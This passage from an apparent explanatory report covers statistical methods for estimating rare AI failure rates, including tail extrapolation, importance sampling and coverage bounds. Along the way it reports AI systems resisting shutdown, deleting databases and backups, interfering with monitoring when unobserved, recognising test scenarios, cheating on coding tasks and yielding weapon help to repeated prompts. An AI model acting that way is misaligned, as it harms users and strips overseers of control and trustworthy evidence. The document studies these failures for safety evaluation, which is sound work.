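5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. For 100,000 contexts, find the score that only 1 in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

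Suppose the fitted line puts the top 1 in 100 contexts at p = 0.0001 and the top 1 in 1,000 at p = 0.001. The score then rises by 0.29 for every tenfold increase in the number of contexts. Extending the line gives a worst elicitation probability of about 0.6% among 10,000 contexts and 2% among 100,000. An ordinary test that ran each of the 1,000 contexts once would probably have shown no failures.

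The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. The highest values drawn from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and in the Gumbel pattern the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with other trends in language models. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but whether to trust it depends on its results.

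### How accurate were the forecasts?

Most of the experiments tested whether Claude models would reveal information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 substances, and Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save money, they usually defined p as the chance that the tested model writes one particular sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any replies.

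These forecasts of the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. In one setting, forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, the Gumbel-tail method was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

Forecasts of the worst prompt were off by a factor of 47 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of well over 1,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 20 with 1,000.

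The method did better in some settings than others. This table converts the average logarithmic errors into factors:

| Failure | Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Bell-curve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one harmful sentence | Worst prompt's p | 47 | 235 |
| Writes one harmful sentence | Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |
| Writes a key word within that sentence | Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
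| Key word anywhere in sampled replies | Worst prompt's p | 1.5 | None |
| Picks a misaligned answer | Worst system prompt's p | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Picks a misaligned answer | Share of system prompts with p above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

The fourth row is the closest to a real test, since it counts failures in sampled replies. The result is good, but it covers one model and at most 10,000 prompts. The last two rows come from multiple-choice questions on topics such as resisting a shutdown, with 100,000 different system prompts. The error of 1.1 is small partly because many of the worst system prompts had high probabilities, which leave little room for error. Models can also act differently from how they answer. Claude Mythos 5, for example, continued attacks that it had called harmful when asked.

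All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment contexts come from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues divided one pool of generated prompts into a "test" set and a "deployment" set. The 72% therefore measures how well the method works when the number of contexts grows, but not when what people ask changes. Real use changes with the school calendar and new features, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

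The forecast can fail even when the distributions match. Suppose that 1 context in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 contexts has a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the ten highest scores don't reflect it. The line in the earlier example would still give a highest failure probability of 2% among 100,000 contexts, but there is a 63% chance that the true figure is 100%. The method suits failures that become gradually more likely from one context to the next, rather than failures caused by a hidden trigger.

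It also takes a lot of compute if the evaluator has to sample replies. With 100 replies per context, a context with p = 0.001 shows no failures 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping sampling early for contexts unlikely to reach the top ten, or using importance sampling to estimate each p.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws from a distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. If p(x) is the chance of drawing x from the original distribution and q(x) is its chance under the failure-prone one, the estimate from k draws is

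(1/k) × [the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the draws that failed].

Oversampling agent tasks and reweighting them, as described earlier, is a simple case of this. Here x can be a context or a single reply.

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain request 12 times in 100,000. In 10 of those cases it presents the reply as educational, and in 2 it just answers. The evaluator makes a weakened copy of the model that is harmful far more often, and draws 1,000 replies from it:

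| Reply | Original model | Weakened copy | Weight of each | Expected number | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, "educational" | 0.01% | 20% | 0.0005 | 200 | 0.10 |
| Harmful, direct | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 99.988% | 70% | Not counted | 700 | 0 |

Dividing the total weight of 0.12 by the 1,000 draws gives an estimated failure rate of 0.00012, or 12 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 0.6 in 100,000. Sampling the original model would take about 3 million replies to reach the same precision, and 1,000 replies from it would have only an 11% chance of containing any failure.

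An ideal copy would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then be 0.00012, and a single draw would give the original model's rate of harmful replies. Nobody can build that copy without already knowing the rate, so practical methods differ mainly in how they try to approximate it.

### How importance sampling goes wrong

Now suppose the weakened copy never gives the "educational" reply. The evaluator sees many direct harmful replies, all with sensible weights, and estimates a rate of 2 in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate. More draws make the evaluator more confident in this estimate without correcting it, because they never produce a failure that has zero probability under the failure-prone distribution.

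The usual precaution is to draw some of the samples, say 10%, from the original distribution. The "educational" reply then has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the mixture, and a weight of 10. In 99% of tests with 1,000 draws, it still won't appear, and the estimate will be about 2 in 100,000. In the other 1%, it appears once and adds 10/1,000, which raises the estimate to about 1,000 in 100,000, more than 80 times the true rate. Almost every test is therefore badly wrong, even though the estimates average out to the true rate over many tests.

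An evaluator can't detect this by checking whether the sample's weights look reasonable, since in 99% of tests they do. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the weights of the failures in a sample can't show that the sample covers the other ways of failing.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues build their weakened copies by activation steering, changing the model's internal activity while it writes. They find the pattern of activity associated with refusing and partly remove it. They can also blend the steered model's probabilities with the original's, or have the steered model write only the first few words and the original write the rest. They use a few of the test requests to choose the combination of settings that should give the most stable weights.

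This gave estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, though only on two models and 20 leading questions for each trait.

The check used 10,000 ordinary replies per request and left out requests where no reply was harmful. It therefore supports the method for probabilities around 1 in 10,000, but not for the far smaller ones it sometimes produces, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

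Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the weakened copy. They rewarded it for moving towards the event and penalised it for straying too far from the original model's probabilities. They tested the method on more than 300 events in two small models, GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma, with independent reference values for probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. In the tests that were easiest to verify, where the event was the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16. That is impressive for such rare events, but it is much easier to define an unusual word and train a model to produce it than to do the same for deception.

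*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the second model. It pauses a batch of half-written replies, makes extra copies of those that seem more likely to end in failure, and drops some of the others. Suppose there are 100 half-written replies with a weight of 0.01 each, and the model's internal activity suggests that two are heading for a failure. The method could continue 50 copies from those two, with a weight of 0.0004 each, and 50 from the other 98, with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the copies from the first group end in failure and none from the second do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

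The estimate is right on average however the replies are grouped, and no failure has zero probability, because the original model writes every word. But a single failure among the replies that looked harmless would add almost 2 percentage points to the estimate, so guessing poorly which replies are promising brings back the problem of large weights.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) explore rare outputs by repeatedly altering a reply and favouring versions with a higher score. They describe this area of research as still in its infancy. Yang and colleagues tried this method of altering replies on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 and found none.

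### Rare failures across many prompts

Agent A's problem requires searching over contexts instead of replies. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified form of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to models with one to four layers and estimated how often a model would rank a chosen token as the most likely next one. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the models' internal numbers, but it can fail if the search finds no input that triggers the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest events such searches often return an estimate of exactly zero.

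The cross-entropy method uses the failures found so far to choose where to search next. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers, which give about 100,000 versions of each problem. The method starts by filling the blanks at random. After each round, it makes the values that appeared in wrongly answered problems somewhat more likely, weighting each failure to correct for the current sampling. After ten rounds, it mixes in some of the original distribution and estimates the failure rate by importance sampling.

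This worked because the errors were concentrated. On one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The largest reduction in samples was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. Most reductions were more than twofold, and a few were close to zero.

The 156-fold figure also depends on how Kim and colleagues define a failure. They ran the model 16 times on each version and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. With four runs instead of 16, the saving on the same problem was 1.06-fold. Majority voting removes occasional wrong answers and leaves the inputs that the model reliably gets wrong, which are the failures this method can find. An agent can delete a database in a single run, so an evaluator shouldn't expect savings near 156-fold for that kind of failure.

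The method also needs some failures to learn from. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 contexts, a first round of 500 contexts has a 99.5% chance of finding none, and the next round is then no better targeted than the first. Although the paper's title mentions "five nines" (99.999% reliability), most of the measured failure rates were well above 1 in 100,000, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures.

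When a failure comes in degrees, an evaluator can estimate its probability in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for replies that are far too long. If 10% of prompts produce a reply above some length, 10% of those exceed a second length and 10% of those exceed a third, the probability of exceeding the third is 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts that produced the longest replies, to get more prompts like them. It needs only the model's replies, so it works on closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

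However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution over token strings, and Eshra and colleagues say their results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The staged approach is also harder to apply to database deletions than to long replies, because most sessions without a deletion don't show how close the agent came to one.

### Long conversations and agent runs

All these results concern a single prompt and a single output, although some vary the prompt or add a system prompt. None estimates the probability of a rare failure in a long conversation or an agent run.

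The main obstacle to importance sampling with a weakened model is that a reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose each token multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. The average weight is always 1. After 100 tokens, a typical run has 50 of each and a weight of about 0.6, which is manageable. After 10,000 tokens, the typical weight is 0.99^5,000, or about 10^−22. The average is still 1 only because a tiny share of runs have enormous weights, and no practical sample will include them. Agent runs can easily reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

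Switching back to the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, would help because only the tokens written by the steered model affect the weight. An evaluator could steer an agent for a few tokens when it encounters a locked file, then let the original model continue. This would miss failures that build up over many steps.

For conversations, Angell and colleagues propose adding a user simulator and multiplying the weights across turns. The simulator's own probabilities cancel out of the weights if the same simulator plays the user throughout, but its mistakes still affect the estimate. If simulated users never get angry, the method will produce a precise estimate that only applies to users who never get angry. Mistakes in simulated tools affect the estimate in the same way.

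Copying promising runs seems a better fit for agents because the original model takes every step, which avoids a long product of ratios. The evaluator would need a way to copy a half-finished run, including its files and the state of every service it uses, and a sign that a run is heading toward failure. Yang and colleagues suggest aiming for something that the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command, even if most runs that reach it are harmless. Too narrow a sign can leave out whole ways of failing, while too broad a sign wastes some runs.

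## Should tests follow how often contexts occur or how bad failures would be?

Evaluators who can estimate how often a rare failure occurs still have to decide how much of their testing budget to spend on it. Suppose a chatbot invents a citation in one conversation in a thousand, and an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records in one session in ten million. Testing contexts in proportion to how often they occur would give a good estimate of the rate of invented citations but almost certainly miss the deletion. Searching for the worst failures might find the deletion, but it wouldn't show how often either failure occurs.

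### The case for following real use

Testing contexts in proportion to real use lets developers forecast what users will encounter and check the forecast after release. If a simulated deployment produces 20 lies about tools in 100,000 replies, the real logs should contain such lies at about the same rate. Williams and colleagues want developers to share both the forecasts and the checks so that outsiders can judge how far to trust the forecasts. A worst-case search doesn't predict what will happen in real use, so developers can't check its results this way.

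Before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, they also predicted that no kind of misaligned behaviour beyond those already listed would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more. Their audit of real conversations found none. This is consistent with the forecast, but an audit that overlooked a new kind of failure would have given the same result.

Sampling from real use also means evaluators don't have to guess which situations will cause trouble, but they still have to judge which failures matter. A single total of all failures would count using a search tool as a calculator the same as giving instructions for a weapon. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of failure leaves the reader to decide how much each one matters.

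Common failures can also do a lot of damage in total. In a podcast episode posted by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the alignment researcher Owain Evans imagines a billion people using ChatGPT every month, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behaviour. If that is the chance per person, the behaviour would affect a million people a month.

Software engineers have had a similar argument. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes "debug testing", which looks for defects to remove, from "operational testing", which measures how reliable a program is in use. *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, by the same researchers, compares the two by how reliable the program is after programmers fix every failure the tests found. Suppose debug testing finds ten bugs that each affect one run in 10 million, while operational testing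 finds one bug that affects one run in 1,000. Fixing that bug prevents 1,000 times as many failures as fixing the other ten.

### The case for searching for the worst

Reliability in this sense counts every failure equally, however bad it is. That is reasonable when a few bad decisions can't do much damage, because the developer can notice the mistakes and retrain the model. It is a poor guide when a single action can do irreversible damage, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

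*SHARP* (2026), a method for scoring social harm, assumes that the worst failures drive harm more than average behaviour does, and summarises a model's replies with risk-sensitive statistics. But it applies them to a fixed set of prompts, and no statistic can account for a dangerous context that the set leaves out.

Attackers don't pick contexts at random either. Suppose a certain prompt gets a model to help with a weapon 1% of the time, and occurs in one ordinary conversation in a billion. A frequency-weighted estimate would put this failure at one in 100 billion conversations. But an attacker who finds the prompt and sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting help at least once.

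Similarly, a model with hidden aims could interfere with its monitoring only when it has the necessary permissions and predicts that nobody will notice. Those contexts could be a tiny share of use but contain most of the danger, so testing a million representative conversations would offer little reassurance.

Anthropic already chooses some of its Petri scenarios by severity, starting from settings where an agent's failure would plausibly be harmful.

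The two camps overlap in practice and disagree mostly about how to split the testing budget between common contexts and severe failures. Williams and colleagues call traditional stress tests crucial for rare, severe risks, and suggest that future simulations could oversample conversations where misconduct is more likely and then correct for the resulting bias.

### Putting frequency and severity in one sum

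The obvious way to split it is by expected harm, which for an average context is

W₁p₁s₁ + W₂p₂s₂ + …,

where W and p are a stratum's weight and failure rate, as before, and s is the severity of a typical failure. Here is an invented example with two strata. All other contexts are assumed never to fail.

| | Common chats | Rare agent context |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Failure rate | 0.001 | 0.01 |
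| Severity | 1 | 10,000 |
| Failures per million contexts | 900 | 1 |
| Harm per million contexts | 900 | 10,000 |

The rare context accounts for about 0.1% of the failures and 92% of the harm. If an evaluator tested 10,000 contexts at random, only about one would be of the rare kind, and there is a 99% chance that the sample would contain no rare-context failure. In that case, the evaluator would estimate the expected harm at about a twelfth of its true level.

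The 92% depends heavily on the severity figure, which is made up. For a severity of s, the rare context's share of the harm is s/(s + 900):

| Severity of the rare failure | Its share of the harm | Tests in the rare context, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 17 |
| 100 | 10% | 338 |
| 900 | 50% | 2,394 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 7,777 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 9,722 |

The last column extends Neyman allocation to harm by giving each stratum tests in proportion to Wᵢsᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). Raising the severity from 100 to 10,000 takes the rare context from a small share of the tests to most of them. Sensible people could easily disagree by that much about how bad it is to lose a database.

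To decide which stratum matters more, the evaluator only has to judge whether one rare failure is worse than 900 common ones, which doesn't require an exact figure. If the common failure is a slightly wrong recipe and the rare one destroys a company's records, most people would easily say yes. The judgment is much harder if the common failure is bad medical advice, and choosing a figure such as 10,000 doesn't make it easier.

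### The Holographic Agent Assessment Framework

Qi and colleagues propose a mix of this kind in their Holographic Agent Assessment Framework. They would divide the possible scenarios into regions, then estimate for each one how often it arises in practice and how costly a failure there would be. An agent's score on a property such as safety is a weighted average,

[the sum of w(s) × m(s)] / [the sum of w(s)],

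where m(s) is its result in scenario s and w(s) is that scenario's weight. If the weights follow real use, the score is a deployment-weighted estimate. If the evaluator raises the weights of dangerous scenarios, it becomes a measure of risk and stops being a forecast. An evaluator who wants both should publish two numbers.

To choose the scenarios, they suggest looking for the set Q that gives the highest value of

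α Cov(Q) + β Risk(Q) + η Comp(Q) − γ Red(Q).

Cov rewards covering more of the space, Risk rewards including high-consequence regions, and Comp rewards scenarios that combine several pressures, such as a deadline and a broken tool. Red penalises near-duplicates. The formula usefully summarises what a test set needs, but Qi and colleagues present it as a design principle rather than a procedure to follow. Someone still has to choose α, β, η and γ, and the choice between frequency and severity is mostly implicit in those values.

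Their demonstration tests only the severity half of the idea. It assigns each of the 100 scenarios described earlier a severity from 1 to 5, but has no data on how often each would occur. A system's risk score is the total severity of the scenarios it failed, divided by the total severity of all 100. Scores ranged from 0.153 for GLM-5 to 0.587 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

The severity weights made almost no difference to the ranking. Counting every failure in the published results equally leaves the 13 systems in the same order, except that two neighbouring pairs swap places and another pair ties. This is partly because the systems mostly failed the same severe scenarios, but a scale from 1 to 5 also limits how much severity can matter. In the example above, capping severity at 5 would reduce the rare context's share of the harm from 92% to 0.6%.

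*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous science questions, has a similar limit. It scores refusals as zero and other replies by multiplying a hazard level from 1 to 5 by a factor between ¼ and 1 for how usable and how new the harmful information is. The worst reply therefore counts 20 times as much as the mildest harmful one. Such scales are fine for ranking replies, but an evaluator who used them in the expected-harm formula would devote nearly all testing to common chats, probably without meaning to.

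### When each approach makes sense

Expected harm is most useful when there is a limit to how severe a failure can be. Suppose one in 100 of the rare failures is 100 times as bad as the others. The average severity then roughly doubles, but testing would probably never reveal one of these extreme failures. Developers can sometimes set a limit themselves, for example by preventing an agent from spending more than $500 of its owner's money. Without such a limit, the severity estimate is largely a guess, and it seems wiser to search for the worst contexts and restrict what the agent can do in them.

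A context can also become more common because people seek it out. In the example, if attackers learn to create the rare context and its weight rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm increases about ninefold, even though the model hasn't changed. For deliberate misuse, evaluators should therefore focus more on how hard it is to find a context that works than on how often that context has come up recently.

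Past weights can also be wrong without an attacker, because the developer can't use old logs to estimate a weight for a tool that the agent didn't have yet. This affects risk-weighted sampling as much as a plain frequency forecast, since both formulas contain W. A worst-case search doesn't need weights, so it is the better first step for a new permission or product. Once people have used the tool for a few weeks, the developer can estimate the weight from new logs.

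Finally, a failure that someone catches and reverses does much less harm. If backups undo 99% of the database deletions, and those deletions then do negligible harm, the average severity falls from 10,000 to 100 and the rare context's share of the harm falls from 92% to 10%. Qi and colleagues count an attempted forbidden action as a violation even when a safeguard blocks it. This is reasonable for judging the agent's behaviour, but an estimate of harm in deployment should take the safeguard into account. The safeguard should count for less if the worry is that the model has hidden aims, because a model that wants to do damage might delete the backups first.

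Tests for a chatbot that recommends recipes should probably follow real use. Tests for an agent with write access to live systems should also include a search for severe failures, even if almost nobody gives agents that access yet.

### Do ordinary prompts and worst-case searches rank models the same way?

The choice between testing for frequency and testing for severity would matter less if ordinary prompts could identify the models that do worst in high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll found some evidence that they can. They ranked 15 models on WildChat prompts by having GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned, without a list of failures to look for. They then compared the ranking with Petri scores from a chart in Leike (2026), *Alignment is not solved*. For the 11 models in both, the rank correlation was 0.97, and the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55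 pairs.

This agreement is surprisingly close, since WildChat consists largely of short everyday chats and Petri's scenarios are designed to bring out behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is correct. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also be less inclined to do something terrible when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday failures, such as complying too readily or making things up. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about high-stakes behaviour.

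Anthropic's first Petri results fit the everyday-failures explanation slightly better. On a scale from 0 to 1, models' average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44, while their scores for deceiving users were all below about 0.08. Deception therefore can't account for most of the differences between models.

Release dates could also produce some of the agreement. Leike describes models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google becoming more aligned during 2025. If everyday and high-stakes behaviour improved over time for separate reasons, the two rankings would still look alike. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Repeating the WildChat test with another judge, o3, hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

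Other evidence is mixed on whether models have a general level of alignment. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that a single factor explained 60% of the variation. Scores on this factor correlated at 0.72 with a measure of general capability, so the factor may partly reflect competence. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, needed three factors to describe eight safety benchmarks, and truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness in refusing requests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that even benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models differently.

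*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) compared a large set of alignment tests across OpenAI's models and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between pairs of tests. The correlation may be low partly because models from one company differ less than models from several.

Overall scores can agree closely even when individual tests correlate this weakly. Suppose there are 100 tests and every pair has a correlation of 0.107. The average of 50 tests would then have a correlation of about 0.86 with the average of the other 50, but only about 0.30 with any single one of them. A WildChat score could therefore predict a model's overall Petri score very well but predict poorly whether the model would resist being shut down. In Petrova and Burden's data, self-preservation was the only behaviour negatively related to the general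 factor, and only slightly (−0.11), though with 24 models the true relationship could be moderately positive or negative.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by ranking models of similar age and capability on Petri's high-stakes failures alone, then comparing that ranking with the WildChat one. The correlation should stay high if good everyday behaviour carries over to high-stakes situations, and fall sharply if Petri's overall score mostly reflected everyday failures.

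Eleven models are too few for this, because a rank correlation among 11 has to reach about 0.6 to be clearly different from zero. The scenarios would also have to be hard enough to produce some failures, since models that all score zero can't be ranked. Leike reports that Claude models since Sonnet 4.5 have scored close to zero on one well-known kind of scenario, which tests whether an agent does things like blackmailing people.

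Changing a model's everyday behaviour would give stronger evidence than comparing released models. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of one model's training data with health conversations and rewarded good behaviour in them. The resulting model did better than one trained without these conversations on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and it scored 0.40 rather than 0.14 for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks. These results give the carry-over explanation some support. Researchers could run Petri's high-stakes scenarios on a pair of models like these.

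They could also run WildChat prompts on a model with a planted fault, such as one of the saboteurs Anthropic trained to test its own audit. If the saboteur gets a normal score, ordinary prompts can't replace the search, even if the two rankings agree closely for released models.

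## What can evaluators honestly claim about coverage?

After the tests, somebody has to write down what they covered. "We tested the model across a wide range of scenarios" could mean any of four things, and some are far harder to establish than others:

| Claim | What evaluators need | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| We tried every category on our list | A list, and tests for each item | The list has gaps, or one test per item was too few |
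| Our sample represents a stated population | Random draws from that population | Readers assume it represents everybody |
| We would probably have seen any failure above a stated rate | Random draws, enough independent tests, and a grader that recognises the failure | Near-identical tests count as independent ones |
| No serious failure exists | A reason to trust the model in contexts nobody tested | Tests alone can't supply that reason |

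A checklist is enough to support a claim about categories, but the claim covers only the categories on the list. Vishwarupe and colleagues had coders check 16 benchmarks against eight properties of how a system works with its users. None of the 16 scored whether a reply helps the user verify it. A developer could run all 16, truthfully report full coverage of the list, and have no evidence about that property. As with pairwise designs, testing a category once proves little if the model fails only occasionally.

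To claim that a sample represents a population, evaluators have to name the population and draw from it at random. Such a sample can still miss rare failures if it is small. Twenty random ChatGPT conversations, for example, would almost certainly miss a failure that affects one conversation in a thousand.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model fails in a share p of the contexts in some population, and an evaluator tests n contexts, each an independent random draw. One test shows no failure with probability 1 − p, so all n show none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

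(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.99%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a set of 300 tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates that an evaluator needs ln(1/η)/ε tests to have a probability 1 − η of encountering something that occurs in a share ε of contexts. For a 95% chance, that is about 3,000 tests if it occurs in 0.1% of contexts, and about 3 million if it occurs in one in a million.

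The bound assumes that the grader never misses a failure. If it recognises only half of them, the limit for 300 clean tests doubles to about 2%. The bound also no longer holds if the developer finds failures, trains them away and reruns the same 300 contexts. A clean second run mostly shows that the developer fixed the model's behaviour in those contexts, so a new limit requires a new random sample.

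### Three hundred runs can be worth 55 tests

Writing 30 scenarios and running each ten times takes less work than writing 300 scenarios. But the runs are not independent, because a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this dependence. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes ρ as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same task.

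With n scenarios and m runs of each, the runs carry about as much information as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, a standard formula that appears in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026). For 30 scenarios, ten runs each and ρ = 0.5, this is 300/5.5, or about 55. No failures in 55 independent tests leaves rates up to about 5% open, five times the limit that the 300 runs seem to give.

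The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide to a record with no failures, but a simple case gives a similar answer. Suppose the model fails about half the time in some "bad" scenarios and never in the others, which makes ρ about 0.5. Ten runs of a bad scenario will nearly always include a failure, so the clean record amounts to 30 clean tests, one per scenario. Up to 9.5% of scenarios could still be bad, and since the model fails in about half the runs of a bad scenario, the overall failure rate could be about 5%.

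Running each scenario more times hardly helps. At ρ = 0.5, the 30 scenarios can never provide more information than 60 independent tests, even with a million runs each. If no run fails, the results also contain no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the evaluator has to use an estimate from an older model or a related failure. Without one, the cautious choice is to count each scenario as a single test, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 9.5%.

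Asking a grader the same question repeatedly also adds little independent information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of the same item by one model, so ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

In the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to publish the full results from its older suite for extreme misconduct. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing somebody for financial crimes. In all three, Haiku 4.5 often stated that it was being tested. Because the variants were similar, Anthropic expected the model to be suspicious throughout, even where it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent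 real situations of that kind.

Anthropic objected mainly that the model recognised the scenarios, but having so few scenarios would have been a serious problem on its own. Suppose such a suite had 100 variants of each of three scenarios, and ρ were 0.5 within a family. The 300 variants would be worth about six independent tests, and a perfect score would not rule out failure rates as high as about 40%.

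### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of failure

So far the evaluator has known which failure to look for. The prediction by Williams and colleagues that GPT-5.4 would show no unlisted kind of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate needed a different calculation. They arrived at that rate, a "detectable-incidence threshold" of 0.00286% or 1 in 35,000, like this:

1. The audit covers about 700,000 real conversations from after the release.
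2. It finds every new kind of failure that appears in at least 10 of them.
3. There are at most 10 new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, each may have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times.
4. A failure meets that standard if its expected number of appearances is at least 20, and 20/700,000 is 0.00286%.

If one appearance were enough and there were only one kind to find, the expected number of appearances would only need to be 3, as in the zero-failure bound, and the threshold would be 0.0004%. Requiring ten appearances raises the expected number to about 16, and allowing for ten kinds raises it to 20. Allowing for a hundred kinds would only raise it to 24, so it doesn't matter much that the limit of ten kinds is a guess.

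The assumption in step 2 matters far more. If the audit detected only a quarter of the occurrences, the threshold would be four times as high. If the audit couldn't detect the new failure, such as slightly poor work that looks like honest mistakes, there would be no threshold. The evidence that the audit works is that, in hindsight, it would have found one fairly common failure, calculator hacking. OpenAI could test step 2 directly by planting ten examples of an invented failure among 700,000 ordinary conversations and checking whether the audit reports it.

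A failure rate below the threshold can still mean many failures. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure with a rate just under 0.00286% would occur about 70,000 times daily. The one-in-10-million catastrophe mentioned earlier is much harder to detect, with under a 10% chance of appearing in a million conversations. An evaluator would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 200 million to meet OpenAI's standard. Extrapolating from near-failures might help estimate such rates, but the claim would then depend on a statistical model as well as on the count.

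### Estimating what the sample missed

A sample also contains some information about the kinds of context it left out. The Good-Turing method estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next draw will be of a type that the sample doesn't contain:

missing mass ≈ (number of types that appear exactly once) / (size of the sample).

Suppose an evaluator sorts 10,000 random conversations by user, task and tools, and 200 combinations appear exactly once. About 2% of future conversations should then involve a combination that isn't in the sample.

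Alan Turing worked out this method while breaking the Enigma code, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot it. One way to see why the method works is to remove one conversation from the sample and check whether its type still appears among the rest. It doesn't if the type appeared exactly once, so the share of such conversations estimates how often one more draw would bring a new type.

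The estimate needs independent draws from the population, so it doesn't work on scenarios that somebody chose or searched for. It can also be imprecise. A guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) implies that, at 95% confidence, the error is at most about 5 percentage points with 10,000 draws and half a point with a million. The guarantee holds for any distribution, so the usual error is probably smaller, but an evaluator who needs a firm limit has to allow for an error of about 5 points with 10,000 conversations.

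The bigger problem is that the correct estimate of the missing mass depends on how finely the evaluator defines a type. If the evaluator sorts the 10,000 conversations into 24 topics, probably no topic will appear just once, so the estimate is zero. Sorting them by exact wording makes nearly every conversation unique, so the estimate is close to 100%.

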